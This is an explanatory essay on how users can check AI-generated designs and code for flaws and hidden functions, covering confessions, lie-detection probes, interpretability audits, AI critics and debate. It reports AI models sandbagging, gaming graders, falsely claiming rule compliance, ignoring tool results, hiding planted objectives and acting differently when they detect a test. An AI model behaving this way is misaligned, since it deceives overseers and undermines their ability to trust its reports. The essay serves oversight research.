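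A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the models' reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Whether a model mentions a hint is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model might mention every hint and still leave out other causes of its answer. Conversely, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from tests on fairly small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

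Training can make omissions more common. In an arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), three quarters of the hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% just by following them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, taught the model to follow the hints, but the model rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention them substantially more often. As with the mount that exploits a flaw in its simulator, the model may learn a shortcut without learning to write about it.

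These tests may make a model's reasoning look less faithful than it is in design work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, but it probably can't design a mount that way.

### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a prompt to write a report listing every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate model scores the report for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lose any of that reward by admitting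 that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, the model then said that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The total includes cases where it behaved well. It would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of all cases, or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

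*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the judge is easy to fool. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time, the model gets more reward by confessing as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This is likely when the model can simply show how it cheated. In the word-count experiment, the same weak judge scored both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about the letters but confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

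The same calculation suggests that the method would stop working if, for example, a hidden function were so subtle that the judge accepted 99% of denials, and the true explanation so complicated that the judge accepted it only 90% of the time. The model would then get a higher average reward for denying the function, so the reward would favour the human simulator.

Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests happened because the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. A later comparison by Barak and colleagues found that training made the model much more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests. The model seemed to do worse on one test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

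Confessions don't replace written reasoning. When Barak and colleagues had another model look for influences such as hints, it often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. They suspect that a confession's fixed structure leaves out problems nobody thought to ask about. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that confessions may become less useful if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, much as Yudkowsky warned about detectors of bad thoughts.

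### How well models predict their own errors

Users may also want to ask the model how likely its output is to be wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. On longer tasks, the Claude models tested became more overconfident as they worked.

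More recent models also overestimate their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the gap between predicted and actual success on computer tasks ranged from 13 to 41 percentage points, and GLM-5.2 had the smallest gaps. A user could reasonably use a model's estimates to decide which outputs to check first, but shouldn't use a stated 90% chance of success to calculate acceptable loss.

Models also seem to predict their own behavior poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule, then compared the predictions with their measured behavior. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28.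 Models also described themselves more favorably than AI agents in general.

A separate model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both used the same record of its past behaviour. A workshop's log of past faults is therefore probably better evidence of how the designer model behaves than the model's own description of its habits.

### A fixed list of questions for separate copies

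A user can combine these findings into a routine check. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole routine, so the evidence for it comes from experiments on its parts.

1. Write the questions before seeing the output, and ask the same ones every time.
2. Ask the copy that produced the output for a confession, since it still has access to its earlier reasoning.
3. Give the output and the specification to several new copies of the model, without the earlier conversation or each other's answers.
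4. Require evidence for each answer, such as a line of code or a temperature at which the mount fails.
5. Investigate every reported flaw and every disagreement, by means that don't rely on the model.

The questions should cover at least three subjects:

| Subject | Questions for a payload mount or a program |
|---|---|
| Misuse | How could someone use this to cause harm? What would they have to change? |
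| Failure conditions | At what loads, temperatures or inputs does it stop meeting the specification? What does it assume about its surroundings? |
| Unrequested features | Which parts does the specification not call for? What does each one do, and what happens without it? |

It may help to ask the model what usually goes wrong with AI-generated designs of this kind, since models describe AI in general less favorably than they describe themselves. A report of a flaw is more useful than a denial that there are any, because the user can often confirm the flaw directly.

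Copies of a model share the same training, so they can miss the same flaws, and asking several copies helps less than running several independent checks. Suppose each copy misses 30% of flaws. If the misses were independent, five copies would all miss a given flaw only about 0.24% of the time. But if no copy can recognise a fifth of all flaws, five copies miss at least 20%, however the user words the questions. Suppose also that 1% of outputs carry a hidden function. Using an output that all five copies have passed is then worth the risk only if the possible loss is below about 41,000 times the benefit when the misses are independent, or about 495 times when the copies share those blind spots. A different model may find some of the flaws that all the copies miss.

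Among *honest errors*, the questions mainly catch those the model can recognise on a second look, such as a conductivity figure copied from the wrong row of a table. They won't catch a false belief that every copy of the model shares.

Asking probably helps most with *missing requirements*, because the model has no reason to hide them. Asking how a technician removes the payload would expose the sealed mount. The user still has to ask about the right subject, as with the fusion generator.

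When the model has *learned to please a grader*, the result of asking it about its output depends on whether it can recognise the shortcut. OpenAI's experiment suggests that a model can learn to admit deliberate cheating. But the model that drifted towards thin ribs may not recognise them as a shortcut, since it may have learned only that they score well.

Sabotage by the model is the hardest problem to catch by asking it, because a model that hid a function on purpose can also lie about it, and new copies may give the same false answer without communicating. Tampering with the design file after the model has finished is easier to find this way. An honest copy given the final file may notice a part that the specification doesn't explain, especially if it can also compare that file with the original.

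## Reading the internals of the model that made the output

If a model has worked out that the mount it designed will overheat, but answers that it won't when asked, the numbers it computed along the way may still contain some sign of that conclusion. *Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining those numbers. If it worked well enough, it would give users something like the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted, without relying on what the model writes.

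### Evidence about the model and evidence about the design

Knowing what a model was computing when it made a design doesn't establish what the design does. Suppose investigators find that, when the model chose thin ribs for a payload mount, its internal state represented that the simulator underestimates how much such ribs heat up. That would be a very good reason to build a thin rib and heat it. But it wouldn't prove that the mount overheats, because the model might have added metal to compensate for the simulator's error.

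Finding nothing suspicious in the internals is weaker evidence than finding something. If the model used the wrong figure for a metal's conductivity, its internals contain the wrong figure and no sign that it is wrong. Reading them also can't show that someone altered the design file afterwards, or that the request didn't mention the technician who has to remove the payload. The method is mainly useful for finding flaws that the model represents as flaws.

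Reading a model's internals also requires access to the model. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) points out that the most widely used coding agents are closed, so their customers can't examine the internals. Those customers have to rely on whatever analysis the developer has published.

### Linear probes

A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a formula that turns one of these lists into a score between 0 and 1:

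p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), and b is a constant. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1.5, 0.5, −2) with b = −0.5. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes very little compute.

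To build a lie detector, researchers label a set of replies as honest or dishonest, record the model's activation for each one, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels. They then choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest replies exceed.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at that threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

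In their own tests, some models lied because a prompt told them to, and 13 had been trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe, and a detector that used the probabilities of the model's answers, had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favoured it because the team had used written reasoning to confirm what the 13 models believed.

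That problem is hard to avoid, because a model that makes a false statement may have come to believe it or may be repeating it out of habit, and neither counts as lying in the sense these researchers use. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Confirming what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that another method has already identified.

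Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results in *Telling FIBS* (2026), partly on the same models. They trained larger probes, which combine activations from several layers and many words, on up to 152,980 conversations. The probes look for statements that the model believes are false. A program or drawing isn't a statement, so they add a question after the model's work, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compare the probe's scores when the reply is "No" and when it is "Yes".

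One test used AI agents that had an ordinary job and a secret second task. Given a random harmful step and a random harmless one, the best probe scored the harmful step higher 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. Guessing would give 50%. The gap was larger at a practical threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the Kimi K3 model.

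They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The probes separated false denials from true ones more than 90% of the time on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last. The median across the eight was 90.8%, while comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie scored 91.3%. On this test, reading the internals added little to what could be learned from those probabilities.

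In the team's most favourable case, a probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of true ones. Suppose a probe did equally well on 100,000 designs, 1% of which contained a hidden function that the model would deny. It would flag 940 of those 1,000 designs and miss 60, but it would also flag 1,980 designs with no hidden function. About two thirds of its alarms would be false, which is acceptable if engineers use the alarms to decide what to examine first.

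The same model behaved differently with different kinds of customer. When it was questioned in a setting where the hidden goal was inactive, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, no better than the probe's false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model, in a sense, believes it has no such goal. Someone questioning a designer model about a mount should therefore probably do so in the conversation where the model designed it.

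Probes can also learn the wrong thing. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes failed on unfamiliar styles of writing when their training examples were too similar to one another, and that more varied examples restored nearly perfect detection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites failures in which the average score fell to 0.376, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. A probe trained only on honest replies can't distinguish what is true from what the model is about to say. If it learned the second, it would label lies as true, so the low scores don't show that those models had learned to hide what they knew.

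### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which covers only the question its trainers chose, a *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into concepts that nobody had to choose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the idea behind this method, *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts overlap and each number contributes to many of them.

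The method has four steps:

1. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is called a *feature*.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature, multiplied by that feature's strength.
3. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation while keeping the number of active features small.
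4. People, or another AI model, label each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

For example, suppose each activation had two numbers but the model represented three concepts: heat as (1, 0), weight as (0, 1) and cost as (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could mean cost at strength 2, or heat at 1.2 plus weight at 1.6. A sparse autoencoder would favour cost because that explanation uses one feature instead of two. This is usually sensible, but the model may actually have been representing heat and weight.

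Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so a dangerous concept could easily be missing from the features found.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much these features help an investigator. They trained models to have hidden behaviours and asked an AI agent to identify each one. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent discovered it in one of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about it. But two tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts,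 and across all the models the autoencoders made little difference.

In another case the autoencoder found a relevant feature, but the agent failed to use it. The model's hidden behaviour was to write programs that gave the right answers only in the tested cases. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human reviewer with a long list of features could easily make the same mistake.

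Researchers are still working on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of notes on unfinished work, calls them a valuable tool and reports a new variety.

### Attribution graphs

Features show which concepts are present, but not how they led to the answer. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features activate one another to produce the answer to one prompt. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

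In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers train a *replacement model*, whose more readable components, called features, imitate some of the original model's computation. They run the prompt through it and trace how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They can then test the result on the original model, such as by suppressing the "Texas" feature to see whether the model still answers "Austin".

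In 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warned that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it showed might come from the replacement model rather than the original. Working out a single graph took hours. Anthropic has since released the method for models that anyone can download, but it doesn't seem to have published a newer success rate.

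Its more recent use of the graphs is narrower. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out an answer while reading the question, and that an "ends in 91" feature from that answer outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool.

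The model happened to be right in this case. But if a designer model reports the temperature it expected instead of the one the simulation returned, an engineer may think she has independent evidence when she has only the model's guess. She can discover the substitution without a graph by comparing the report with the simulation's log, but the graph helps explain why it happened.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

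The arithmetic case comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The Anthropic team introduced a method that describes activations in English. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
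2. The *reconstructor* receives only that text and tries to recreate the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies for making the recreated activation as close as possible to the original.

For an activation h and a description z, the training reduces the average of:

‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, and the formula adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The team compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the description accounts for 70% of the variation. The finished systems reached 60% to 80%.

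A simple test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". According to the description of Claude's activation at the end of that line, Claude was already planning to end the next one with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change to the activation. The method worked only about half the time, with Claude ending the couplet in "mouse" or "house". This is fairly good evidence that the description had picked up a real plan.

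The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby words were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up what the model was thinking.

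Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. If the verbalizer always wrote "copper" when the activation represented aluminium, the reconstructor could learn to treat "copper" as aluminium and still recreate the activation perfectly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the general point that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recreate the activation.

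*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the problem using a scoring model and 40 conversations. The scoring model rated the true description of an activation higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one to four false claims, it rated the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time. A description can therefore match its activation closely and still be wrong about the detail an engineer cares about, such as whether the model that made the design predicted that the ribs would fail.

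More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's tests, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Chen slowed the increase by training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that a description could fit. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports methods that reduced the number of false claims, including using several layers and positions at once. One of its tests measures whether the descriptions reveal that a model has silently made something up, which is close to what a user would want to know. Every test score improved early in training, but some got worse when training continued.

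### Searching for a hidden objective

The best test of these tools is to plant something in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a secret objective. Three found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

The model's objective was to do whatever it believed the *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training, would rate highly. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that found 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. The teams that succeeded could search the training data, which contained those documents, so their success doesn't show how much examining the internals helped.

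Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a newer AI auditor and withheld the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor identified the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the activations, and in less than 3% when it couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found this described as a known bias of reward models in one of the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders revealed a chocolate feature but not the motive behind it.

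With a success rate of 15%, one clean audit provides almost no reassurance. If a user thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective, a clean result would lower it only to about 8.6%. Repeating the audit 20 times on this model would give more than a 90% chance of finding the objective at least once. But about 17 of the 20 audits would miss it, and the user would have to work out which reports to believe.

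AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if any of them was right. The best results came from tools that used another AI to write many varied prompts and never looked inside the model:

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
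| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the model has to finish | 51.6% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Tools that used the internals helped on the easiest models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. But they made the agent slightly worse on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained hardest not to confess, which are probably the most relevant to a user who fears sabotage. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might use the same tools better.

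Sheshadri and colleagues also cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Audits before release

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report how they tested it. The testing of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview included reading the models' activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what this contributed.

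The most important finding was that Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise that it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. When researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same. The percentages are rough because the team read 50 words or word-parts from each reply and counted the reply if any one of them showed awareness. Even so, a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, so its good behaviour there is less reassuring.

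Reading activations also helped to explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found some in which someone had translated only the question into English.

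The example from the Mythos Preview system card is closer to the problem of checking a design. The model had to write a script without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and claimed in a line at the top of the script that it had not. The model wrote nothing to explain why, but in the descriptions of its activations, the line appeared as a trick to mislead the grader.

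In all these cases, reading the internals helped people explain a model's behaviour or judge how far to trust a test. That is useful, but it falls far short of certifying that a model has no harmful aims.

### Whether it can become a reliable test

Amodei argued in 2025 that such certification was possible and urgently needed. He wanted a "brain scan" that would very probably detect tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again. He argued that behaviour can't settle whether a model has these tendencies, since asking it whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he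 feared that powerful AI would arrive first.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that people apply a double standard. They correctly see that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but overlook equally serious problems with reading its internals. Interpretability tools always leave some error, and nobody knows how to prove that deception is absent. Unless there is a breakthrough, he expects neither testing behaviour nor reading internals to be highly reliable against AI much more capable than people, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would use both, because they may fail in different ways.

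One commenter suggested that researchers could avoid the problem of proving absence if they understood 99.9% of a model, by running only that part and discarding the rest. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A third supported Amodei, arguing that companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into doing the same for their test models, so a real product's internals may be much more reliable evidence than its words.

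Boaz Barak, who later worked on training models to confess, argues instead in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for making AI do what people intend. He points out that people already rely on companies and software they don't fully understand, by making them meet specifications. He also suspects that the concepts inside a model are inherently messy, so any description simple enough for people to follow will have exceptions, and safety depends on them. He still thinks interpretability could be a useful diagnostic, for example to check whether one training method produces more deception than another.

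Barak's comparison with ordinary software is only partly reassuring for someone checking a design, because a specification can't exclude a hidden function that nobody thought to forbid. That is one reason to want to know what the model was doing. But his objection about exceptions is hard to answer with the current evidence. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, which they call the *weak hope*. They consider the *strong hope*, that lie detectors could support claims such as being 95% sure that a model lacks a certain goal, well out of reach.

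In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had since given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, in favour of work it can test on today's models. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are among the field's simplest tools. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised his view of the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead". Barak doesn't seem to have revised his position, and his work on confessions relies on what models write rather than on their activations.

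Anthropic's own results are the best evidence for judging Amodei's forecast. Its newest method clearly improved on earlier ones, but an auditor that finds a planted objective in 15% of attempts is far from reliably detecting most problems, and 2027 is about to begin. His longer estimate, between 2030 and 2035, could still prove right.

### Hidden functions in a particular design

Nearly all of this research concerns a model's general tendencies or its behavior in a conversation. But a user with a finished program wants to know whether it contains something she didn't ask for. Nobody seems to have published a study in which investigators found a deliberately hidden function in a particular program, chip or physical design by examining the internals of the model that made it.

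The Mythos script is probably the closest case, but anyone who read the code could see the offending macro. Reading the internals therefore showed why the misleading line was there, rather than uncovering a function that nobody had noticed. Some of the AuditBench models habitually put flaws into certain programs, but the agent had to name the habit, not find the flaw in a given program.

Wiryadi used five models that anyone can download to review code they hadn't written. He trained a probe on each model's activations, using pairs of Python functions with one vulnerable and one repaired version, then tested it on 147 real vulnerabilities of different kinds from those in training. The probe gave the vulnerable version the higher risk score in 61% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In their written verdicts, the same models judged both versions the same in 72% to 97% of pairs.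 This approach works even if the designer model is closed, but it can't reveal what that model intended. The study also tested only flaws that people had already found and fixed.

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses probes to read the model's state before it begins writing code and predict whether the program will work and be secure. These predictions could help a user decide which programs to inspect first, but not where in a program to look. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with deliberately hidden functions in AI-written chip designs, but its defence changes how the model selects words and does not involve reading the model's internals.

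Researchers could run the missing experiment on programs fairly easily. They could train a model to hide known functions in some of its code, then compare how many of those functions reviewers find with and without access to the model's activations. The amount of computation needed would be an obstacle for large designs. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 words or word-parts for every one it examines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to examine more than about 10,000 words or word-parts in a single transcript. Many programs are longer than that, so reviewers would first have to decide which parts looked suspicious enough to examine with the autoencoder.

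## Second opinions from other AI systems and independent tools

A user who can't read a model's internals can still have a different system look for faults in its output. A *critic* is an AI model that reads an output and identifies specific flaws. If the critic reports that a program fails on a particular input, the user can run the program on that input to check. Christiano made this argument for AI critics in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. A proof checker can also serve as the second system, but it needs a formal claim and a proof, while a critic can start from the design alone.

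### What critics find

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's work. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only the stronger model's argument.

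The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mainly by reducing the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing measurable. A user can test for both problems beforehand by giving the critic and the judge some outputs with known faults.

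It also matters which model does the reviewing. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviews of 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by new sessions of the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's skill rather than from its being different. A review in a new session also scored about the same as one in the original conversation, so questioning fresh copies of the designer model may add little.

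AI critics can do well on much harder material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI models. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers offers less variety than its size suggests. The ratings also don't measure how many of each paper's flaws the reviewers found.

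### Interactive proofs

A critic's failure to find a problem is only weak evidence that there is none. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a weak checker questions a far more powerful system, the *prover*, and can end up almost certain that the prover's claim is true. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) gives a simple example in which a prover tells a colour-blind checker that two otherwise identical wallets are red and green.

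1. The checker puts the wallets behind her back and either swaps them or doesn't, at random.
2. She shows them again and asks which is red.
3. She repeats this as often as she likes.

If the wallets were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. This works for the same reason as Freivalds' check on multiplied tables: the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices.

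A similar method can check a count. Suppose a prover claims that exactly one 64-bit code opens a lock. The checker asks how many of the opening codes start with 0 and how many start with 1. The two answers must add up to one, so if the original claim is false, at least one answer is false too. She continues with the next digit, and after 64 rounds she reaches a claim she can check herself. If she followed up on only one answer each round, chosen at random, she would often pick a true one and miss the false one. The full method therefore uses algebra to combine the two cases into a single claim, which is almost always false if the previous claim was false.

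That would show whether the lock meets its "never" requirement without trying every code, but the prover might need an impractical amount of computation. The hope in the 2021 paper is to use such methods to prove that a general AI is safe. This would first require a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody knows how to write.

### Debate

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the mathematics with human judgment and has a second AI ask the questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how it might work for a large change to a program:

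1. The designer model submits the change and claims that it is correct.
2. An equally capable critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The designer model goes through the function step by step to defend it.
4. The critic picks one step and claims that a library function doesn't behave as the designer model assumes.
5. The designer model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version.
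6. A human judge looks up which version is installed and declares a winner.

The judge sees the arguments but only has to settle the last, narrow claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) supports this with a mathematical result showing that a judge can decide correctly after inspecting very little of the transcript.

The honest model should win. If the change is correct and the designer model defends it truthfully, every step in its argument is true, and the critic loses whichever step it challenges. If the change is wrong, at least one step must be false, and the critic can pursue that step until the judge can see the error. This assumes the critic can find the false step.

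### Arguments too tangled to judge

A critic can't always find the error in an argument. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that this is false, but finding a factor would take far too long, so it has to guess which range to challenge. It will probably pick one that contains no factor and lose.

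Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with this:

1. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.
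5. The prover earns more the larger the errors it correctly identifies, and the estimator loses the same amount.

If one of the 100 ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of being free of factors. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably find a probability that is far off, and it earns almost no reward.

Some correct arguments also lose, because the estimator can defeat an argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. The original paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 fixed this.

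Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method for the same problems. The critic either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the argument loses, or picks one of its parts to examine. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the designer model reports that two thirds of them do. If the claim is actually false, the model must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks at random from the supposedly supportive two thirds then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misdescribed one:

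(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If the model had reported 50 supportive papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50. An argument like that fails under the new rules.

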